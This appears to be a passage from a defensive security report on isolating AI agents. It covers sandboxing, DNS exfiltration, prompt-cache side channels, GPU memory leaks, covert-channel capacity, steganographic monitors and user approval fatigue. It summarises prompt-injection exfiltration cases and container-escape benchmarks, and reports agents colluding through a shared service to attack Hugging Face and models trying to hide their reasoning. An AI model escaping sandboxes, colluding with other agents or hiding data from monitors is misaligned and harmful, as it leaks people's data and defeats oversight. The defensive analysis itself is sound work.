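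|---|---|---|
| Code-hosting site | Open a pull request | Anyone, if the repository is public |
| Email service | Send a message | Anyone with an email address |
| AI company's API | Upload a file | Whoever owns the account |
| Web page fetcher | Open an address | The page's owner and any site it redirects to |
| Internal file store | Save a file | Every other instance that can read the store |

Claude Cowork's leak is an example of the third row. The last row matters even if everything on the list is inside the company, because a shared service can reconnect two isolated instances. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents that were meant to be separate communicated through a shared internal service and jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

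A list of approved addresses achieved a perfect score in Lan and colleagues' test, but the attacker's address was obviously not on the list. They give further reasons not to rely on that score. An attacker may take over a legitimate site on the list, or use a trusted site that redirects visitors to any address the attacker supplies, so a filter should check every redirect. Even a strict filter on web requests may miss data sent through name lookups, which computers use to find a website's numerical address. Lan and colleagues didn't test that route.

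A connector may also gain access to the client's network. The protocol's security guide describes how a malicious server can give the client web addresses to open during login. If those addresses belong to the company's private network, the client may fetch internal data, such as cloud passwords, and return some of it to the server in an error message. The guide recommends blocking private addresses and sending the client's traffic through a proxy that enforces the block. The proxy has to check the address when it connects, because an attacker can make a domain name point to a safe address during an earlier check and to an internal one afterwards.

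### Connecting the Sender

Suppose the furniture company keeps its own mail server but installs an outside supplier's connector so that the Sender can use it. The Sender needs to do only one thing, which is to send one reply to one customer. The company can apply each control to that task:

| Control | For the Sender | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for each instance and task | A token that can send one message to the address on the order, then expires | A harmful message to that address |
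| Secret held outside the agent | A proxy adds the token, so the Sender never sees it | A deceived Sender can still send its one message |
| Narrow tool interface | The tool accepts only the text of the reply, and ordinary code fills in the recipient | Data that the Sender hides in the text |
| Pinned and reviewed connector | One exact version, with a tool description that the company wrote | Harmful code that the reviewer missed |
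| Restricted egress for the connector | The connector can contact only the company's mail server | Anything the mail server agrees to deliver |

The narrow interface is the most effective protection against a deceived Sender. Many email tools accept a list of recipients, copies and attachments, any of which can be used to send data to the wrong person. If the Sender can't choose the recipient, it can't follow an instruction to email a stranger.

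These limits on the Sender would not stop a connector like postmark-mcp, which adds a recipient after the Sender has finished, so the mail server has to make the last check. When the gate approves an answer, it can give the order's address directly to the mail server, bypassing the Sender and the connector. The server then delivers one message to that address and rejects any other recipient, including a hidden one. The company's main claim already assumes that the mail server works correctly, so the check adds a rule to the trusted base but no new component. If the company used an outside email service instead, that service would have to enforce the rule. Its operator could read every reply, so the company would have to add the operator to its table of flows as another observer.

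Even with the recipient fixed, a malicious connector could save text from one customer's reply and insert it into the next customer's. The mail server would deliver the message because the address is correct. The company can prevent this by starting a new copy of the connector for each reply, with no data kept from earlier ones. It could also have the gate send the mail server a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code calculated from the exact wording, so that the server can reject a changed message. This check works if the gate fills in a fixed template, but not if the Sender writes freely, because the gate then never receives the final wording.

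## Shared machines, caches and networks

The furniture company's main claim depends on its virtual machines keeping the agents apart. But the Reader, Records and the Sender may still share a physical server, a name server for looking up internet addresses, and a model provider. Any of these can carry data between agents that share no messages, tools or credentials.

How much an attacker can do with a shared machine depends largely on whether the agent can run code. A deceived agent with a command line can explore the machine and try many ways to leak data, while an agent that can only fill in the fields of a few narrow tools has far fewer. The Reader only has to extract an order number and a question type, so the company shouldn't give it a command line, though agents that write software or analyse spreadsheets usually need one.

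### The operating-system kernel

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send network traffic. The kernel is supposed to refuse any request for another program's data. An attacker who finds a flaw that makes it grant such a request can read everything else on that computer. The common ways to separate agents differ mainly in which kernel handles their requests.

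| Method | Kernel that handles the agent's requests | What an attacker has to defeat | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own kernel, which all its containers share | The host's kernel, the container software or a careless setting | The weakest separation of the three |
| Sandboxed kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program and passes on only some requests | The substitute, then the host's kernel | Slower requests, and some software doesn't work |
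| Virtual machine | A separate kernel for each machine | The hypervisor, the program that divides the hardware between virtual machines | More memory and a slower start |

The largest AI providers typically use sandboxed kernels or small virtual machines, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026). Much open-source agent software, and many tools that developers run on their own computers, use ordinary Docker containers because they are fast and compatible with most programs. A developer who installs such a tool may get the weakest kind of separation without choosing it.

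### How well models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench to test whether AI models can escape a container. Each model gets a command line inside the container and has to read a file outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

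The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately included. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern a container's settings or the software that runs it, and six concern the kernel. The researchers told the models that the goal was to escape, but not which weakness to find. Each model had five attempts at each task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

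The six easiest tasks involve common mistakes, such as giving a container full administrative powers or letting it change the host's system folders. The large models usually escaped in these tasks. On the seven tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. Neither solved any of the five hardest, two of which targeted the kernel. The models had some success with the easier kernel tasks, so Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) made containers sound stronger than they were when it reported in March that kernel-level exploits remained unsolved.

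Within two months of publication, the researchers tested several newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task, including the hardest, previously unsolved ones, at least once in five attempts. They had also raised the token limit to 100 million, which may explain some of the improvement. Mythos Preview still failed 14 runs, and it crashed its own sandbox in all of them. On a real system, a crash would end the attack and might alert someone.

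A low score on the benchmark can be poor evidence that a container is secure, because a model that gives up or refuses may still be able to escape. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before reaching the token limit. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. An attacker could include the same kind of hint in a prompt injection.

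The scores also don't measure how often an agent would escape from a real container. Correct settings and timely updates would remove all 18 weaknesses. But the benchmark contains no unknown flaws, and IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited such flaws. Correct settings are also hard to guarantee. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended escape routes, two of which relied on default login details that the researchers had left in place.

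Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using a hypervisor at minimum, with containers inside the virtual machines to remove privileges a program doesn't need. The furniture company's separate virtual machines for the Reader and Records meet that standard, but two containers in one virtual machine would not.

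There is less evidence about how well virtual machines contain current models. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor and on hardware, so Mythos Preview's results don't measure its ability to carry out either. Some security specialists distrust virtual machines. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on sandboxing agents, cites an August 2026 post by the security company Trail of Bits titled "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents". The furniture company has only three agents, so it could afford to run the Reader and Records on separate physical computers. An attacker who defeated the hypervisor would then still have to cross the network to reach customer data.

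### Name lookups

Even a strong virtual machine does not stop data from leaving over the network. Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), includes a code interpreter that runs programs an agent writes. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine. AWS's documentation described the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode as having no external access, but in March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust (2026) showed that programs in this mode could still look up the names of outside websites.

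A name lookup starts with a query to a name server. If that server doesn't have the site's address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can then read the full name in the query, and part of that name can be stolen text. The data leaves in the query itself, so a firewall that blocks the later connection to the site doesn't stop the leak.

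BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could use lookups to send commands to the interpreter and to get files out. The attacker first needed a way to run harmful code there, which may be possible when an agent writes code after reading a stranger's spreadsheet.

BeyondTrust had reported the problem to AWS in September 2025. AWS introduced a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode allowed name lookups so that programs could reach S3, its file storage service. The product's *Resource management* documentation page now describes the mode as providing limited external access. AWS closed the route on 15 April 2026, after BeyondTrust published its findings.

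Any isolation claim that a customer based on the original description was false from the start, whether this behaviour was intended or a vulnerability. The name of a network setting is therefore weak evidence of isolation, and an engineer should test from inside the instance which connections and lookups succeed.

Mariusz Gebala, a cloud engineer, ran such a test on 26 April. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026) reports that programs in Sandbox mode could no longer look up outside domain names and could connect only to S3. He also tested VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's private network and which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, but the interpreter could still look up outside domain names because the network's default name server forwards queries automatically. The lookups failed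 once he added a filter that allowed only AWS domain names.

Gebala tested one region and did not send any data out, so his result shows only that name lookups got through. AWS had said, correctly, that VPC mode gives customers control over these lookups, but customers have to set up the filter themselves.

Gebala points out that an agent with access to S3 might also be tricked into saving data in an attacker's storage, if its permissions allow it. He didn't test this, but the same weakness let data leave Claude Cowork through an approved address. A company can prevent this by limiting the agent's permissions to specific storage that the company owns.

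### Traffic inside the company

Machines on the same internal network can often contact each other directly. At the furniture company, the firewall should block every connection between the Reader's machine and Records' machine except the one that carries the order number and question type. It should also block connections from the Reader to the database, even though the Reader has no password, because the database software may have flaws that allow access without one.

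Some network limits work only if the agent cooperates. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scale that rates sandbox controls from 0 to 4. A control that the program can ignore, such as a setting to send web requests through a proxy, rates only 1. A deceived agent that can run code may bypass the proxy. To prevent this, a firewall has to reject all traffic that doesn't come through the proxy, and the agent must have no way to change the firewall's rules.

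### Cached prompts

Agents on separate computers may still share the service that runs their model. The model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if two prompts start with the same text, the service can save its results for that text from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the second answer start sooner.

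If several customers share a cache, one can learn something about another's prompts through a side channel, the response time. A fast response to a long prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test that shows whether a provider shares its cache between customers:

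1. One account, playing the victim, sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. A second account, playing the attacker, sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers measure how long the first token of the response takes.
3. The attacker's account also sends a completely new random prompt, which can't be in the cache, and the researchers measure that time too.
4. They collect 250 times of each kind and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

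The researchers set the threshold so strictly that, if a provider had no cache, the test would wrongly detect a cache less than once in 100 million tries. For some services, the victim had to send the prompt up to 25 times, perhaps because the provider had several servers with separate caches.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 model providers and detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI, one of the seven, the shared cache was for a model that converts text into numbers for search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared a cache only between accounts in the same organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

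The results are two years old, so they don't show what any provider does today. A company can repeat the test with two of its own accounts, and each test cost the researchers less than $10. However, a negative result is not conclusive. The researchers found no difference in DeepSeek's response times even though DeepSeek had a cache, which it kept separate for each user.

### What an attacker could learn from a cache

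Timing works better for confirming a guess than for reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct someone else's prompt one token at a time because they couldn't reliably tell whether one more token matched. Repeating a measurement is also difficult, since the attacker's own prompt goes into the cache. Short prompts are safer too, because the difference in response times was fairly clear at about 1,000 tokens or more but faded as prompts got shorter.

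Gu and colleagues warn that an attack might be easier if the attacker knows a template and has to guess only the personal details in it. Agents' prompts often fit this pattern, with the same long instructions each time and a different record. A guess is much easier to confirm when the record comes first. Suppose each of Records' prompts started with a customer's record, followed by 3,000 tokens of instructions. If an attacker knew the instructions, a correct guess at the record would match the whole prompt and a wrong guess would match almost nothing, so the response times would differ clearly. If the instructions came first, a correct guess would add only the record's few tokens to the match. The effect of the order follows from how the cache works, though Gu and colleagues did not test it. Putting the instructions first also saves the most computing.

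A customer who times the furniture company's replies would probably learn nothing about the cache, because each reply depends on three agents and a mail server. A deceived Reader is a greater concern because, if it could send any prompt to the provider under the same organisation as Records, it could test guesses about customers and pass on the answers in web addresses. The company should therefore give the Reader its own account in a separate organisation, as Gu and colleagues suggest for employees with different access to information.

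### The price of separate caches

Separate caches remove the leak between users but may require the provider to process the same text more than once. Gu and colleagues expect little repeated processing because different users rarely send long prompts with the same beginning, but they did not measure it.

That argument holds for strangers but not for copies of the same agent. If the company answers 1,000 emails a day and Records' instructions are 3,000 tokens long, a separate cache for each email would mean processing three million tokens of identical instructions every day. With one cache for all copies of Records, the provider could reuse most of that work. A separate cache for each *kind* of agent adds almost no processing, since the Reader and Records have different instructions.

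The company can keep most of the savings by giving each kind of agent its own cache and storing only the instructions there, if the provider allows that. The instructions contain no customer data, so a fast response would reveal nothing about a customer. A provider can also delay its responses to cached prompts until they take as long as responses to uncached ones. This removes the speed advantage of caching, but the provider still does less computing.

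### Leftover accelerator memory

For a company that runs its own models, another shared resource to check is the accelerator. This chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), does the model's calculations. Programs that share a GPU should not be able to read each other's data, but some GPUs did not clear a small, fast part of their memory after a program used it.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how one program could read data that another program had left in the local memory of a GPU they shared. On one AMD card running a model with 7 billion parameters, about 181 megabytes leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination.

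According to AMD's security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, the leak could expose one user's or application's data to another. Separating the users' files would not have helped, because the data was in the GPU's own memory. AMD's remedy is a new operating mode that clears the data between programs and prevents them from running on the GPU at the same time. Programs then have to take turns, which could leave part of an expensive chip idle.

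To exploit this kind of flaw, an attacker needs to run their own program on the shared GPU. An attacker who controls only what the Reader writes can't do this, because the program on the GPU is still the one that runs the model. The furniture company can avoid most of the risk by never running an agent's code on a machine that has the model's GPU. If it uses a hosted model, the provider has to maintain the same separation between customers, and the company can do little to check that it does.

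### Stored data

Instances also share databases, file stores, backups and logs. A service that stores data for many users is supposed to give each user only their own data. The bug in Asana's connector could have given users other people's data. Running each user's agent in its own virtual machine would not have prevented this, because the bug was in the service they all used.

One safeguard is to make such mistakes return no data. At the furniture company, the database could repeat the gate's check that the order number and email address belong together. If a bug combined one customer's address with another's order number, the agent would get an empty result instead of the wrong customer's delivery date. Ordinary code should supply the address from the incoming email, since an agent might supply the wrong one.

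Permissions can also undo the separation between instances. BeyondTrust found that the default permissions in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore let an agent read every file in the account's S3 storage, use all its tables in a database service and retrieve every password in its password store. Some open-source examples used the same permissions. Two code interpreters with these defaults would run in separate virtual machines, but each could read whatever the other had saved. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise warns that broad permissions in AgentCore can lead to data theft.

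Data can also stay on a machine after a task ends. If the company reuses one virtual machine for several emails, a file from the first customer's case may still be there when a deceived agent handles the next email. Starting each agent on a clean copy of the machine and deleting that copy afterwards prevents this, as long as the copy can't save to a shared disk.

### A checklist for the furniture company

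The company's claim includes the virtual machines in the trusted base but omits the model provider, which receives everything in Records' prompts. The engineers should add the provider, the firewall and the name filter to the trusted base. They can then go through the shared resources one by one.

| Shared resource | What the company should do | What it still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Use a separate virtual machine for each agent, and install updates promptly | Flaws in the hypervisor |
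| Physical server | Run the Reader on a different computer from Records | The network between them |
| Internal network | Block all connections except the ones each agent needs | Harmful values in permitted requests |
| Name server | Allow lookups only for approved names, and test this from inside each machine | Data sent through an approved service |
| Cloud storage | Limit each agent's permissions to its own named storage | Mistakes in the permissions |
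| Model provider's cache | Use a separate organisation for the Reader, and put fixed instructions before customer data | The provider's own handling of prompts |
| Accelerator | Keep agents' code off the machine that runs the model | Flaws at the provider, if the model is hosted |
| Customer database | Return a record only if the order number and email address match | An attacker who controls the customer's mailbox |
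| Temporary files | Start each agent from a clean copy, and delete the machine afterwards | Errors in the clean copy itself |
| Logs and backups | Store Records' logs where the Reader and the Sender can't open them | Staff who can read the logs |

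## Covert channels in permitted outputs

Even if the furniture company has worked through the whole checklist and its agents share nothing that an attacker can use, an agent still has to write to customers. An attacker who controls that agent, or the one that supplies the contents of its replies, can use the replies to carry stolen data, even though each one goes to the right person and answers the right question.

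### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it needs some of the confidential data to do its job. A leak is also harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves the customer no evidence.

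Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a program saving the data in a file that its owner can open. Less obviously, the amount on the customer's bill can encode data, and the program's owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can detect the slowdown. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send a message reliably through any nonzero slowdown, however small, although the rate may be very low.

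He called the slowdown a covert channel and the bill a legitimate one, because the program is supposed to produce a bill. Some later researchers call both covert channels.

Lampson thought it quite impractical to forbid a confined program from calling any other program, although that would be the safest rule. He proposed instead that the program keep no memory between jobs, which the company achieves by using a fresh copy of the Sender for each reply. Anything the program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer must also determine everything that goes into the remaining channels. For the bill, the customer works out the price from published terms, and the program can only accept or refuse the job.

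The furniture company can do the same with delivery questions. The gate fills in a fixed template and ordinary code sends it at a fixed time, so no agent controls the wording or the timing. This leaves the Sender with nothing to do, and it doesn't work for warranty claims, which need free-text replies. For customers who will accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much the channel can carry.

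### Why scanners and address lists are not enough

Companies commonly control outgoing messages with a list of approved destinations and a scanner that searches for recognisable secrets such as card numbers. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that a message can pass both checks and look normal to a human reader, yet still carry stolen data.

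An agent can put the data in what it writes, in when and how much it sends, or in what it chooses to do.

| Where the data is | What the agent varies | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Wording, invisible characters, the order of items, fine details of an image | A fixed template, or a program that rewrites the message |
| Timing and size | When it sends a message, how often, and how long the message is | A fixed schedule and a fixed length |
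| Choice of action | Whether it sends anything, which tool it uses, which link it opens | Ordinary code that makes the choice |

Choices of action are easy to overlook as a channel because each action may be harmless on its own. If the Reader opens one of 16 links in an email, the log records a permitted page visit, and a scanner that reads only text has nothing to inspect. But someone who can see which page it chose may receive up to four bits, enough to answer four yes-or-no questions.

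### Measuring what a channel can carry

The capacity of a channel is the greatest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain the standard way to calculate it. Let *X* be the signal that the sender chooses and *Y* the signal that the receiver sees. H(*X*) is the receiver's uncertainty about *X* beforehand, measured in bits, and H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing *Y*. The difference is the mutual information,

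I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*).

The capacity is the highest value of I(*X*; *Y*) that the sender can achieve by changing how often they use each signal.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a day, and an attacker controls one yes-or-no choice in each. If the receiver reads every choice correctly, each message carries at most one bit, so the channel carries at most 1,000 bits a day. If the receiver misreads a fraction *e* of the choices, with "yes" and "no" equally affected, the capacity per message is

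C = 1 − H(*e*), where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

At an error rate of 11%, H(*e*) is almost exactly 0.5, which leaves half a bit per message. An attacker who wants a 128-bit encryption key therefore needs about 256 messages, roughly double the 128 needed without errors. The figure of 256 is a theoretical minimum that applies to long transmissions, and a secret this short would take somewhat more.

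The same channel is a serious threat to some data but almost no threat to other data. The times below assume no errors and messages spread evenly over the day.

| What the attacker wants | Size in bits | Time at 1,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a named person is a customer | 1 | Under two minutes |
| A 16-digit card number | 54 | About 80 minutes |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | About three hours |
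| A 10-megabyte file | 80 million | 80,000 days, or about 219 years |

A slow channel therefore endangers short secrets that stay valuable, such as keys, passwords, card numbers and the answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question. The furniture company's whole customer database would take too long to leak this way, but an attacker who got the database password through the channel and could reach the database from outside could then copy everything by a faster route.

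Keeping the password in a proxy prevents this. If an agent has to hold a key itself, it helps if the key expires quickly. At 1,000 bits a day, the agent could leak only about a third of a 128-bit key in an hour.

### Small secrets and low capacities

Capacity measures a channel's long-run rate, so it can be misleading for a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero, so the capacity is zero, yet the first four bits arrive without errors within 15 units of time. Another of their example channels carries 100 bits immediately and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but those 100 bits could be most of a 128-bit key.

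Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies the length of message that the system's owner will tolerate leaking, how quickly, and how accurately. The furniture company might tolerate a leak of 20 bits of a key before the key expires, but not one accurate bit about whether a named person is a customer.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, a work on covert channels, similarly distinguishes between systems that fail as soon as a small, fixed amount of information gets out and systems that fail only if information keeps leaking at a high enough rate. Most companies have data that carries each kind of risk, so one limit won't suit all of it.

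Adding noise doesn't solve the problem either, because it delays a leak without preventing it. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) consider a channel that delivers one yes-or-no answer about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of them wrong. An attacker who has the same answer sent repeatedly and accepts the version that arrives more often can be 99% confident of it after about five hours.

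### The Orange Book's limits

The best-known official limits come from the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983 and nicknamed the Orange Book. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It lists channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It recommends that, where possible, a system be able to audit the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

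Gligor (1993) writes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the official companion to the criteria, that no specific policy justifies the two lower limits, and uses two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data. In the first, a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second from a collection of up to 10,000 classified satellite images. An attacker would get about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably detect such long use. Gligor considers the threat negligible, even though the channel's rate is 100 times what the Orange Book calls "high".

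The second is a system that creates 64-bit encryption keys, each lasting one eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes. Gligor suggests limiting the channel to 0.002 bits per second, so that a key expires before all of it leaks.

Agents are often closer to the second example. The channel that leaks 1,000 bits a day runs at about 0.012 bits per second. That is far below the rate the Orange Book accepts and below the rate at which it recommends auditing, but the channel can leak a 128-bit key in about three hours.

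The limits also work poorly for large numbers of agents because they apply to each channel separately. Gligor notes that channels used in parallel can add up, but that the criteria neither require nor recommend accounting for this. Suppose 100 copies of an agent hold the same key and each can leak 0.05 bits per second. Each channel is below the audit threshold, but together they could leak the key in about 26 seconds if an attacker can see all the copies' outputs. A company should therefore set one combined limit for all instances that hold the same secret, and count output to every destination that the same attacker might control toward that limit.

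Even a complete audit may not reveal what an attacker has taken. According to Gligor, investigators generally can't recover the leaked information from the records, because the sender can encrypt it first.

Proctor and Neumann reject acceptable leak rates for most systems. They doubt that many security officers care how quickly a secret gets out rather than whether it does. They make exceptions for data that stops being secret before it could leak and for data worth less than the attack would cost. They describe a design with no covert channels between levels of secrecy, because each level has its own hardware with no electronic connection to the others. Only people can then move data between levels, which makes the system slow and inconvenient. The furniture company can't isolate its system this completely because the system has to answer customers automatically.

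### A monitor for agents' messages

Metere has designed a monitor that applies these ideas to agents. His company, Enclawed, develops it and includes it in a product, so he has a commercial interest in the results. He assumes that an attacker has already deceived the agent but has not compromised the monitor or the machine it runs on. The monitor then processes every outgoing text message in several ways:

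1. **Normalising.** It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and puts the fields of structured data in a standard order.
2. **Detection.** It blocks recognisable credentials and estimates how much hidden data the message could hold.
3. **Rewriting.** It standardises spacing, punctuation and some choices of wording. A language model can also rephrase the whole message.
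4. **Rate limits.** It limits the number and volume of messages and can release them on a fixed schedule.
5. **A bit budget.** Each destination has an allowance that refills at a set rate. Suspicious messages use it up, and once it is empty the monitor delays or blocks any more of them.

The estimates are deliberately high. If a message contains a block of base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, the monitor counts six bits for every character. A harmless attachment can therefore use up the budget.

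Metere wrote fifteen encoders to test the monitor. These programs hide random bits in text, images, audio or the timing of messages. A matching decoder then tried to recover the bits from whatever the monitor let through. He measured the remaining capacity as the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. He did not use the formula 1 − H(*e*), where *e* is the decoder's error rate, because a decoder that only guesses is rarely right exactly half the time in a small sample, and the formula would then show a small false capacity. He also applied a standard correction because small samples tend to inflate mutual information.

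With every defence turned on, fourteen of the fifteen encoders transmitted no data. The other one hid data in the overall brightness of images, which the monitor can't make uniform without ruining them. The monitor's default setting limits this channel to three bits per image.

The default settings for text are much weaker. Four of the text channels stayed completely open because the monitor only logs them by default, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. It flagged all four in every trial, so a company that kept the defaults would be warned, but the data would still get out.

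Releasing messages at a constant rate would make customers wait longer for replies, but the delay is worthwhile because this method closed the timing channel. When the monitor only rounded sending times to set intervals, about a fifth of the channel's capacity remained.

Metere concedes that one bit can always pass, because an agent can choose whether to send a message. This applies every time the agent has that choice, so an agent that can send or withhold 1,000 messages a day has the same 1,000-bit channel as in the worked example, even if the monitor removes everything hidden in the messages. The remedy is to give the agent fewer such choices or to have ordinary code decide when a reply goes out.

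### What the fifteen encoders leave untested

Capacity depends on the best possible encoding, and each of Metere's encoders uses only one. A result of zero therefore means that a particular encoder-decoder pair failed, and a better pair might still get data through. He recommends that companies add encoders suited to their own field, since a bank and a hospital send different kinds of messages.

Metere reports no tests of some known channels. One is message size, which he lists among the routes a monitor should cover. Another is an agent's choice of tool or link, which a monitor that sees only outgoing text would probably miss.

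The tests of wording are narrow too. They cover choices between synonyms, between contracted and full forms, and between active and passive sentences. The monitor removes these choices by always substituting the same standard version. But an agent can also vary the order of its clauses, its tone or which details it mentions, and Metere acknowledges that no finite set of rules covers every such choice. The model that rephrases whole messages is supposed to handle these, but he left it out of the benchmark because its output varies from run to run. Hostile text might also deceive that model, and if the model is unavailable, the monitor lets the message through without rephrasing it.

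The bit budget may not make up for this. The amount deducted depends on the monitor's estimate of how suspicious a message is, so a message that looks like ordinary prose could use little or none of the budget. A company could instead deduct a fixed amount for every message, however innocent it looks. That would limit hidden text, but also how many customers the company could answer.

### Ordinary text that hides other text

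Steganography means hiding one message inside another that looks innocent, and language models have made it easier. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) presents a way to do this with a language model without making the visible text longer than the hidden text, so a reader can't rely on unusual length as a warning sign.

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can guarantee that text containing a hidden message is undetectable. Metere cites methods with mathematical proofs that no statistical test can detect them, and concludes that a defence based on detection alone will fail. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* cautions that formal models of steganography rest on rather unrealistic assumptions, such as knowing exactly how plausible any possible text is. Some hidden messages may therefore be detectable in practice, but a company still can't conclude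 that a message is clean just because its scanner found nothing.

A program that uses a language model to hide text is different from a model that hides text unaided. *NEST*, a February 2026 study of whether models can conceal their reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, found that the leading models could not yet do this reliably. It cites two 2025 papers with similar findings, one on training models to reason in subtle ways and the other on reasoning in ciphers.

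These results are only mildly reassuring for data exfiltration. A model reasoning in hidden text has to get many steps right without writing them openly, whereas leaking a key only requires passing on a short string it already has, and answering a yes-or-no question takes a single bit. Models have also improved since February. If an agent can run code, it may be able to hide data with a program even if it couldn't do so unaided, which is another reason not to give the Sender a command line.

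### Limiting the company's own replies

If the furniture company's gate checks only the format of Records' answers, an attacker who controls Records could leak a 128-bit key in 19 replies, at just under seven bits each. If the company limited each order to three answers a day, the leak would take a week through a single order, but an attacker who has placed ten orders could receive all 19 replies in one day.

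Having the gate look up the status and date itself would be more effective, because Records could no longer put false values in a reply. The company would hardly need Records for delivery questions, and it could send the replies at fixed times so that their timing doesn't reveal how long a lookup took.

Answering a warranty claim still requires an agent that can write a letter freely, and the company has no dependable way to check that letter for hidden data. The company should therefore start a new instance for each claim and give it only information that the customer is allowed to see. The agent could still hide information in the letter, but only information the customer is allowed to see.

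## Leaks that pass through the user

Suppose the furniture company puts an employee in charge of warranty claims. The Reader summarises each customer's letter in one window, and Records answers her questions about the customer's order in another. She approves each reply before it goes out and copies text between the windows when that is quicker than retyping it.

The Reader can't open the database and Records can't contact anyone outside, but the user can look up any customer, email anyone and visit any website. She therefore connects the two instances, and the company's controls on messages, tools and machines don't apply to her. The OMNI-LEAK attacks also depended on a user, since the planted text did nothing until someone with access to the private table asked a question.

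Under the company's claim, support staff aren't outsiders, so a support worker is allowed to see customers' records. She could leak them by approving a harmful request, opening a link that carries data, pasting a record into another service, or giving an agent a hostile file.

### Approving a harmful request

Many designs rely on a person to refuse whatever the isolation fails to stop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how hard this can be. A user asks an agent to check some invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and nothing in the request shows what the file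 contains.

People also stop reading requests when they see too many. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns of habituation, in which users approve risky actions without reviewing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports this, reporting that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the percentage alone doesn't prove carelessness.

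Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

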